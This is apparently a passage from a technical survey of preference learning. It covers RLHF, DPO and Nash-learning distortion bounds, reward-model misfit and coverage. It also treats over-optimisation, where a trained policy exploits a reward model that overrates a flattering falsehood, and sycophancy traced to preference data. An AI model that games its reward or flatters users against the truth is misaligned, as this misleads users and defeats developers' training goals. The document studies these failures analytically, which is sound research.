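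The developer could work out which topic is the grant by asking each person two questions. Suppose everyone compares topic 1 with topic 2 and with topic 3, and the errors are independent. If topic 1 is the grant, it wins both comparisons 31% of the time, because the same low-income students choose it twice. If it isn't, it wins both 25% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to learn the full distribution of preferences, under mild conditions on how utilities depend on a response's features. But the method has to track which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and Nash learning can't improve on the factor above, even with several comparisons per person.

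### Why Nash learning attains it

The upper bound comes from trapping the logistic curve between two straight lines. Let s = σ(β) − ½. For a difference d between 0 and 1, the curve σ(βd) − ½ starts at zero with slope β/4 and then flattens, reaching s at d = 1. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero and above the straight line between its endpoints:

s · d ≤ σ(βd) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · d

For any utilities between 0 and 1, it follows that

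σ(β(u(a) − u(b))) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · u(a) − s · u(b)

If the person likes a at least as much as b, the tangent gives an upper bound of (β/4) · (u(a) − u(b)). Replacing β/4 with the smaller number s in front of u(b) cannot lower this bound. If the person prefers b, the lower line gives an upper bound of s · (u(a) − u(b)), and replacing s with β/4 in front of u(a) cannot lower that bound.

The right-hand side is linear in the two utilities, so the inequality survives averaging over people. Write U for a response's average utility and P for its pooled win rate. Then

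P(a beats b) − ½ ≤ (β/4) · U(a) − s · U(b)

If a wins at least half the time, the left-hand side isn't negative, so U(b) is at most U(a) times (β/4)/s, which is exactly the unavoidable factor. The inequality also holds for policies after averaging over their responses. Since the von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility, its distortion can't exceed that factor. The same argument works under a KL constraint, because Nash learning then competes with every policy the constraint allows.

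The ratio also explains the effect of noise. As β grows, the tangent gets steeper without limit, but s can't exceed ½. The wider the gap between the two lines, the more a mild preference can look like a strong one.

### How much worse RLHF can be

Without a KL constraint, RLHF always picks the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues bound its distortion by using the inequality twice, once to compare that response with the best one and once to compare it with a randomly drawn rival. This squares the factor:

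| β | Nash learning | RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | at most 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | at most 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | at most 25.0 |

They also show that when β is large, the worst case for RLHF is at least about β, twice the factor for Nash learning.

With a KL constraint, the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially in β. Take β = 5 and the following utilities, which follow Gölz and colleagues' construction:

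| | 97% of people | 3% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Response b | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| Response c | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

Suppose the developer draws c 99% of the time when choosing responses to compare. Almost all the evidence about a and b then comes from comparisons with c, in which a wins 3.2% of the time and b wins 3.6%. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the reference policy almost never writes c, the KL constraint can prevent the trained policy from writing it often while leaving a free choice between a and b. RLHF then picks b and loses a factor of 6.5. With β = 10, a similar example with a minority of 0.02% loses a factor of 500. Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 71% of the time.

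DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any fixed β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) makes this contrast less damaging to RLHF by tracing the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference policy writes. The paper studies a version of RLHF that caps the fitted rewards. In a representative case, this version's distortion is proportional to βB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency among the compared responses and its frequency under the reference policy. With no mismatch, the distortion grows in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning, although the constant may be larger. A developer who collects comparisons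 between the reference policy's responses therefore risks much less distortion than one who reuses comparisons from a very different model.

These bounds matter for leaderboards too. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the responses of two anonymous models, ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pooled votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could therefore be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. They are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

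All these ratios depend on where zero lies on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility in the 100-topic example changes no one's choices but reduces the ratio from about 2.5 to 1.1. A distortion of 2.53 is therefore alarming only if zero utility means a response is worthless. The bounds also describe the worst population that the assumptions allow. Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6 as a realistic value, meaning that in 1% of comparisons between the best and worst possible responses, people choose the worst. The factor is then 2.34, which they consider a reasonable worst case.

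### Objections to the von Neumann winner

The von Neumann winner protects a minority only as far as the bound on the average does. If one response beats every other with 51% of the votes, the policy always gives that response, and the other 49% of the votes have no effect. In the grant example with β = 10, Nash learning leaves the grant out, just as RLHF does. It also has the weakness described earlier, that winning 60% of comparisons by a little can outweigh losing the other 40% disastrously.

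Near-copies of a response are another difficulty, because language models produce paraphrases all the time. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability the von Neumann winner gives to that answer. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding a slightly different version can change the probabilities, however small the difference. The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy for reward models that gives less weight to responses with many others close to them, but the developer has to decide when two responses count as close.

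When there is a cycle, the policy has to choose at random, so two people who ask the same question may get conflicting answers. That seems a fair way to reflect disagreement on a question of taste. It is harder to defend for advice that people will act on, where a consistent second-best answer may be more useful.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot that knows something about its users doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If the company in the grant example knows each customer's income, it can mention the grant only to low-income students. This raises the average utility to 0.28, from 0.20 for the best single answer, and the developer doesn't have to trade one group off against the other.

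If every user belongs to exactly one group, the developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But groups usually overlap. A user may be young, a parent and an expert, and with K groups there can be 2^K combinations, most of them with few members. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that avoids splitting the data in this way:

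1. Keep a weight and a set of response probabilities for each group.
2. When a user arrives, mix the probabilities of all the groups to which the user belongs, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
3. Ask the user for one comparison. Adjust the probabilities for each of those groups towards the winner, and raise the weights of groups whose probabilities did better than the mixture.
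4. After training, use the average of the policies from all the rounds.

With enough comparisons, no fixed policy beats this one by more than a small margin within any group. By the straight-line argument, each group's distortion is then at most about (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

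The guarantee can't be improved in general, because knowing which group a person belongs to may not help predict what they want. But if nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL constraint allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one error-free comparison per person in the training data. One of the six groups was everyone, and the other five were based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group.

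| Method | Coffee | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method with one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Each option equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, serving the four coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than either method that ignored the groups. Those methods raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. The groupwise method beat random serving by much less than it beat Nash learning. In the sky test, random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

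The results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem. Without errors, β and the bound are both infinite. When Brodkey and colleagues simulated errors with β = 4, the worst-group distortion for coffee was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning. Even with these simulated errors and about 3,000 comparisons, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 0.85 for the whole population at 95% confidence, and the largest possible margin is 1. Brodkey and colleagues also chose the coffee groups by judgment after seeing part of the data.

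Coffee is also an easy case because no one is harmed if experts and beginners drink different things. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised answers can narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe. For political or factual questions, a group's favourite answer may not be the one the developer should give it.

### Is average utility the right target?

Distortion treats average utility as the intended objective. Averaging requires a common unit, which people's choices don't supply. If we multiply all of one student's utilities by ten, that student still ranks every response and every lottery in the same order, but a different response can have the highest average utility. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Many economists have since avoided such comparisons.

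The objection applies directly to Gölz and colleagues' model, which fixes the exchange rate between people by giving everyone the same β. If people differ in how carefully they choose, the model treats a decisive person as one who cares more. A hesitant student with a lot at stake then counts for less than a confident one with little at stake. Putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 isn't neutral either, because it can give the same range to someone who hardly cares which answer they get and someone whose place at university depends on it. Payments don't solve the problem when incomes differ, because the students who most need to hear about the grant are the ones who can least afford to pay for the information.

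Those who reject comparing utility between people can still defend the von Neumann winner, because it only counts choices and needs no common unit. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no ordinary voting rule can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that the von Neumann winner is the only rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of those requirements. On this view, the goal is majority support rather than average utility, so the distortion bound is irrelevant.

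The drawback of this view is that it gives no reason to mention the grant. Most people would say, even without an exact exchange rate, that the low-income students lose more than the others gain. In the table at the start of this section, mentioning the grant is better on average as long as one unit of utility for a low-income student is worth more than 0.4 units for a high-income student, so a rough comparison is enough here, though it wouldn't be in a closer case.

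Some people who accept comparing utilities between people still object to averaging them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, also favours the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. It partly answers Robbins as well, because scaling one person's utilities by ten scales every response's product by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, Nash welfare still needs a meaningful zero for each person.

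One comparison per person isn't enough to pursue this goal either, because a population that is indifferent between two responses and one that is bitterly divided can both split 50–50. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A method that gives more weight to strong preferences also gives people a reason to exaggerate them.

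## What a fitted reward model and the policy trained on it converge to

Fitting a reward model produces scores even when no scores could match the judge's choices. Suppose a judge compares three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90%, and C beats A 60%. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores still produces a ranking, but the order depends on how often each pair is compared.

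### When the win rates fit

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for a perfect fit. Each response y must have a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating z are always h(y)/h(z). The score is then ln h(y). The odds around any loop must therefore multiply to 1, but here they multiply to 9 × 9 × 1.5 = 121.5, so a perfect fit is impossible.

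The condition always holds if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two sources that work independently of each other. For instance, a developer might have a strong model write all the preferred responses and a weak model write all the rejected ones. The score is then

r(x, y) = ln[p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write y. A response that the strong model writes 20% of the time and the weak model 5% of the time scores ln 4, or 1.39. The fit is perfect, but the score only measures how typical the response is of the strong model. If the strong model often opens with a greeting, greetings raise the score whether or not users want them.

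Pukdee and colleagues warn that the condition may fail when developers make the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related.

### How the choice of pairs can reverse a ranking

The scores converge even when no perfect fit exists. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the judge's win rate and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often the developer compares it. The fit is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the judge under this weighting.

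Suppose the developer compares C with A k times as often as each of the other pairs. At the lowest point of the loss, the derivative for B's score is zero only if B lies exactly halfway between A and C. If A leads B by d, then B leads C by d and A leads C by 2d. The derivative for A's score gives

σ(d) − 0.9 + k · [σ(2d) − 0.4] = 0

The left-hand side rises with d and equals 0.1k − 0.4 when d = 0. So d is positive when k is below 4 and negative when k is above 4.

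| | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 90% | 60% | none |
| Fit, k = 1 | 60% | 60% | 30% | A, B, C |
| Fit, k = 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | all tied |
| Fit, k = 10 | 47% | 47% | 56% | C, B, A |

With k = 10, the fit gets two lopsided comparisons the wrong way round in order to match one close comparison.

A developer can cause this by accident. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, which writes A and C each more than four times as often as B, then k is above 4. Changing the reference policy can therefore reverse the ranking even if the judge's preferences stay the same. The von Neumann winner doesn't depend on these frequencies, provided the developer has enough comparisons of every pair to estimate that pair's win rate. It writes A and C four-ninths of the time each and B one-ninth of the time.

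Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory with two simulated judges. One followed Bradley–Terry exactly, and the other didn't but had the same closest Bradley–Terry scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores had a typical error of 0.10 for the first judge and 0.07 for the second, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first and 6.6 for the second. More data would keep shrinking the win-rate error for the first judge, but much of the error for the second would remain.

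### How much data the fit needs

Even when the model fits, some datasets give the right ordering much sooner than others. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the true difference between the two responses' scores. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs link the responses the developer cares about. If a developer compares only A with B and C with D, connectivity is zero. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D would leave every fitted win rate the same but could move C from below A to above it.

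More formally, take two candidate scoring functions. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of their average squared disagreement on the compared pairs to the variance of their difference over the responses of interest. For any threshold m, the share of pairs that the fitted model orders correctly is then at least

(share of pairs with margin at least m) − constant × complexity / (m² × connectivity)

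For a model of fixed size, the complexity term usually shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the connectivity therefore requires four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, and halving all the margins requires 16 times as many.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons that they had relabelled with a stronger reward model.

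| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had smaller margins than the two safety-focused datasets but did better, which suggests that connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

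### Which errors in the reward change the policy

Not every error in a reward model affects the policy. Skalse and colleagues work out which ones do for agents that act over several steps. If a judge with Bradley–Terry errors compares complete runs of a task, even unlimited answers leave two things about the reward undetermined.

A reward can arrive earlier or later in a run without changing the run's total. For example, a coding agent could earn 3 points when its program compiles, or one step later. If the developer discounts later rewards, the delayed reward must be slightly larger to keep the total the same. Moving rewards in this way, which theorists call potential shaping, doesn't change the best policy, with or without a bonus for randomness.

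The answers also don't determine the reward for any step that can't occur in the training environment. This is harmless until the developer uses the reward model somewhere else. For example, if a cleaning robot trains in a house without stairs, no comparison shows how bad it is to fall down stairs.

Exact comparisons also leave at least the reward's scale undetermined. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that this scale affects a policy trained with a fixed-weight bonus for randomness, just as it does in RLHF.

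### Penalty or constraint

The formula for the KL-penalised policy, which DPO takes as its starting point, follows from rearranging the objective. For one prompt, training maximises

average of r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

over responses y drawn from π. Call the policy in the formula π\*, so that π\*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve for r, as DPO does, the objective becomes

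β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy.

Doubling every reward changes the policy in the same way as halving β. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1, with β = 1, doubling the rewards raises the better response's probability from 73% to 88%.

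With a KL constraint, doubling the reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it doubles the average reward of every policy within the limit. In the example, a limit of 0.111 gives 73% before and after doubling. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) explains that a constraint amounts to a penalty whose weight adjusts to meet the limit. Doubling the reward therefore doubles the weight.

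A constraint therefore removes the need to know the scale of the reward, as long as the scale is the same for every prompt. Knowing how the responses rank is still not enough when there are three or more, because the best policy can depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

Actual training may also fail to reach π\*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward achievable at each level of divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to that limit. DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of it.

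*Beyond RLHF* (2025) objects to the penalty itself. A developer should rely less on the reference policy as data accumulate, so β should shrink. But as β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, and if β stays fixed, the policy still depends on the reference policy however much data there is. The paper instead assumes that an ideal language model exists and that the judge's odds of preferring one response to another equal the ratio of the ideal model's probabilities for the two, raised to some power γ.

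Suppose the ideal model writes response a 80% of the time and b 20%, and the reference policy already matches it. RLHF with β = γ multiplies the reference odds of 4 by another 4, which moves the policy away from the ideal, to writing a 94% of the time. Adding an entropy term to the objective corrects this. The paper proves that its methods converge to the ideal model, with a KL error proportional to 1/n. But it makes the strong assumption that judges prefer responses the ideal model would write more often, when a judge may like an unusual wording just as much as a common one.

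### Learning a policy with an unknown link

With a KL constraint, a developer may not need to know the link function either. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses the fact that the best policy within the limit has the form derived above for some β. For two responses y and z to the same prompt, let

t = ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − ln[π(z)/π₀(z)]

For the best policy, the difference in reward is βt, so the judge's win rate is an increasing function of t. β is unknown, but it only stretches this function, which is also unknown. The developer can therefore look for a policy for which some increasing function of t fits the judge's choices. DPO does the same but assumes the function is logistic.

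Kallus needs several assumptions:

- The win rate depends only on the difference in reward, through one link function that applies to every prompt.
- Training can produce the best policy within the limit, and the limit is tight enough to rule out always giving the top response.
- The compared pairs cover the responses that the reference policy writes. Drawing both responses from that policy is enough.
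- Responses vary enough that small differences in reward add up to large ones.

The last assumption avoids the problem found by Wang and colleagues, that an unknown link can make the best policy impossible to identify. Suppose we replace every reward difference u with m(u), where m is increasing, and adjust the link to keep the win rates the same. Reward differences must still add up, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v) for the differences that occur. Many curved functions satisfy this in their example, which has only three outcomes. If differences of every size occur, only m(u) = a · u satisfies it, and the factor a doesn't change the best policy under the KL limit.

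Kallus proves guarantees for three methods. PSPO fits the policy and an increasing link together and converges to the best policy, though at an unknown rate. OSPO estimates the link by averaging the judge's answers over pairs with similar values of t. RSPO compares pairs with each other, since t should be higher for a pair where the judge chose the first response than for one where the judge chose the second.

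For simple policy classes, the errors of OSPO and RSPO shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. For one richer class, the error bounds are about n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated judges whose link gradually departed from the logistic curve. At the largest departure, a judge picked the better option only 51% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.5, and 94% of the time when they differed by 2. With 1,000 comparisons and ten possible actions, all the methods did well under the logistic link. As the link changed, average reward fell for DPO and for the practical version of RSPO, which uses a logistic loss. PSPO's average reward stayed roughly flat at a lower level, and OSPO's was the highest throughout.

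In a second test, Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. A reward model supplied the true rewards, and simulated judges chose between the responses. DPO again got worse as the link changed, but this time RSPO was the most stable alternative, while PSPO and OSPO were noisier. There were only four runs, and Kallus advises interpreting the results qualitatively.

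Neither test allowed the link to vary between prompts, and a varying link is the harder problem for developers. Kallus notes that if the link can differ from pair to pair, comparisons generally can't determine a flexible reward function even up to scale.

### Why accuracy on the compared pairs isn't enough

A reward model can be almost perfect on the pairs that people compared and still produce a terrible policy, because training changes which responses the policy writes. Suppose the reference policy nearly always writes ordinary answers worth 0, but one response in 1,000 is a flattering falsehood worth −5. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but gives the falsehood +10.

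If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the falsehood appears in 0.2% of pairs. The model's predicted win rates are exact for all other pairs, and its average error is about 0.2 percentage points. But with β = 1, the penalised policy multiplies the falsehood's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and produces it 96% of the time. Average utility falls from almost zero to −4.8.

More data would expose this mistake, since 100,000 pairs would include the falsehood about 200 times. But if the reference policy wrote it only once in a million responses, it would probably not appear in 100,000 pairs. With β = 0.5, the trained policy would still write it 99.8% of the time.

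A KL constraint limits how often the policy can write the falsehood. If the divergence can't exceed 1, the limit is 22% of the time in the first case and about 10% in the second.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss from using an imperfect reward can grow exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. They also show that averaging the scores of many reward models brings this loss toward zero as the number of models grows, if their errors average out. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share, so it wouldn't help if every model had learned to reward flattery.

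Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the gap between reward accuracy and policy quality can persist with any amount of data. In their model, a response's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the judge follows Bradley–Terry. The average squared error in reward differences on the compared pairs then shrinks in proportion to d/n. Their counterexample has four responses, and we can give its features names. Suppose that a needless apology lowers the reward by 1 and a worked example raises it by 0.1:

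| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Apology and example | −0.9 |
| Apology only | −1 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Example only | 0.1 |

The developer compares the first two responses n − 1 times and compares "apology only" with "neither" just once. The judge has a 27% chance of picking the apology in that one comparison. If it does, the fitted model gives apologies a positive weight, and the policy that maximises the fitted reward always apologises, for a loss of about 1.

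The other n − 1 comparisons reveal only the value of the worked example, so they can't correct the mistake. As n grows, the average error on the compared pairs goes to zero because the mistake affects only one of them, but the expected loss stays at about 0.27, above the lower bound of 0.1 from Zhu and colleagues' theorem. Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity measure would reveal the problem because it shrinks in proportion to 1/n here.

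### Covering the best policy

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. The developer considers all the reward functions that are reasonably consistent with the comparisons and rates each policy by the one that is least favourable to it. With high probability, the loss of the policy with the best rating is then at most about

constant × √(d/n) × coverage

where the coverage factor is small if the compared pairs pin down the value of the best policy relative to some baseline. In the example, the best response differs from "neither" only by the worked example, and the data determine the value of that very precisely. They show almost nothing about apologies, so the pessimistic method avoids them and finds the best response once n is large. The comparisons therefore don't have to cover every response, as long as they cover the ones that the best policy would write.

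Later work often measures coverage by the largest ratio of the best policy's probability of a response to the data-generating policy's. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), if this ratio is infinite, no method can guarantee an improvement on the data-generating policy.

With a KL penalty, the ratio is finite if the compared responses come from the reference policy and the rewards are bounded. By the formula for π\*, it is at most e^(range/β), where the range is the highest reward minus the lowest. For a range of 3, this bound is about 20 when β = 1 and about 10¹³ when β = 0.1. A small β therefore allows a better policy in principle but can make the guarantee useless.

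*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that covering the optimal policy is both necessary and sufficient for learning from a fixed dataset in one-step problems with a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) applies the same kind of condition to tasks with several steps. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how researchers improved the bound on the error from about 1/√n to about 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes 10 times as many comparisons instead of 100. This error is the shortfall from the optimum of the penalised objective, so a developer who sets the penalty weight β very high may reach that optimum quickly and still have a policy that barely improves on the reference.

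These results are hard to apply to a neural network. Zhu and colleagues note that their pessimistic method may not apply directly to one, and they see InstructGPT's penalty for diverging from the reference policy as a rough substitute. When the reward isn't linear in known features, their error bound also includes a term that doesn't shrink as n grows.

Another remedy is to collect more comparisons where there are few. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs that differ in ways the existing comparisons cover worst, which in the example would mean asking about apologies again. A developer can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's own responses and refit the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated refitting slows the deterioration, but each round helps less than the one before.

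### How much optimisation the data can support

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the fitted reward but lowers the true one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs and a reward that overrates two low-quality outputs, both initially rare. As β falls, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then drops to 0.40 by β = 0.05.

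Experiments with language models show a similar curve. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones on its choices. The true reward first grew with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then levelled off or fell. According to the 2026 survey, DPO deteriorates similarly at high divergence, even though it has no separate reward model.

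Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the useful amount of divergence depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. If every response suits every prompt, the average gain from M comparisons and a KL limit of K is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

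The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. At best, the policy could pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The limit on the gain is 4.7 standard deviations with 30,000 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Ten times as much data therefore raises that limit by only about 10% and justifies raising the KL limit by only ln 10, or 2.3.

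To test this law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used up to 300,000 comparisons to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true reward and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. This is good evidence for the slow growth with M, particularly because the law also held for noisy labels and different methods of optimisation. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a real reward model can learn from one response about similar ones, which is impossible under the theory's assumption that rewards are independent. The judge was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a fitted reward diverges from people's true preferences.

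Collecting numerical scores instead of comparisons doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model to predict an expert model's scores directly. The policy over-optimised it within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and did so again after every update that realigned the reward model with the expert. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust.

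## Comparisons that consistently favour the wrong answer

A patient who never makes a random error can still lead the optician to the wrong lens. Suppose that a lens of power −2 gives the least blur, but the patient always picks the lens that makes the letters look blacker, and they look blackest at −3. Let f(x) = |x + 2| be the blur at power x, and let g(x) = |x + 3|, so that the patient always picks the lens with the smaller g. The answers are consistent, so bisection ends at −3. The earlier convergence theorems still hold, but for g instead of f, because the methods use only the answers.

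Repeating a comparison averages out independent errors but not a lasting bias, which affects every vote. Suppose labelers like long answers, so each picks the longer and worse of two responses with probability 0.7. The majority of 58 independent votes is then wrong at least 99% of the time, and extra votes only make the developer more confident in g.

Real labels seem to contain systematic errors as well as random ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

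### What the wrong objective can cost

The damage is limited if some order-preserving version of g stays close to f. Let h = φ(g), where φ is strictly increasing, and suppose that |h(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every option x. Let a be the best option by g, and therefore also by h, and let b be the best option by f. Then

f(a) ≤ h(a) + ε ≤ h(b) + ε ≤ f(b) + 2ε

The outer steps hold because h is close to f, and the middle step holds because a is the best option under h. Choosing by g therefore loses at most 2ε. In the lens example, g itself is within 1 of f everywhere, so the bound is 2, and the patient's choice loses 1.

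The bound depends on the judge's worst mistake, not the average one. If the judge prefers x to y although x's true cost is D higher, h must give x a lower value than y, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two true costs by D/2 or more. For a finite list of options, the smallest achievable ε is essentially half the cost difference in the worst such mistake, so it can be large even when the judge ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly.

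For policies, as for the earlier gambles, an order-preserving version of g isn't enough. But if the scores used in training are within ε of the true utilities, apart from a constant for each prompt, the same argument applies to averages. It still applies with a KL penalty, because a policy's penalty is the same whether we use the scores or the true utilities. In the previous section's example, the reward model overrated one flattering falsehood by 15. Lowering all the scores by 7.5 gives ε = 7.5, so the bound allows a loss of 15, however rarely the reference policy writes the falsehood.

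### Why the answers can't reveal the bias

Suppose that for another patient the blackest letters are also the sharpest, so the blur really is |x + 3|. This patient would answer every possible question the same way as the biased one, so the optician can't tell from the answers whether ε is 0 or 1.

The usual quality checks fail for the same reason. Win rates can be perfectly consistent with one another whatever the scores measure, and a reward model fitted to g predicts the judge's future choices well. Checking whether judges agree may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that labelers who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which such a check won't remove.

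*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested two of these checks. When Wu secretly swapped people's recorded choices between texts, 91% of the swaps went unnoticed, so asking labelers to confirm their answers may catch few errors. Wu also found that, in models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the training labels halved the reward signal but barely changed the standard accuracy measure.

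Information about true outcomes can expose a bias. If the optician measures the blur of two lenses directly and finds that the patient prefers the one with 2 units more blur, ε is at least 1. But finding no such pair in a sample doesn't prove that ε is small, because the worst mistake may be outside the sample.

### Do people prefer agreement?

A chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with users when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for the cause in the helpfulness comparisons of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. It used logistic regression to predict which response people chose from the features of each response. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also tended to prefer truthful responses.

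Newer evidence narrows this finding. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

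| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right, so that part isn't a bias. The last row is more worrying, at least for Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded. Sycophancy also has sources other than preference data. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training.

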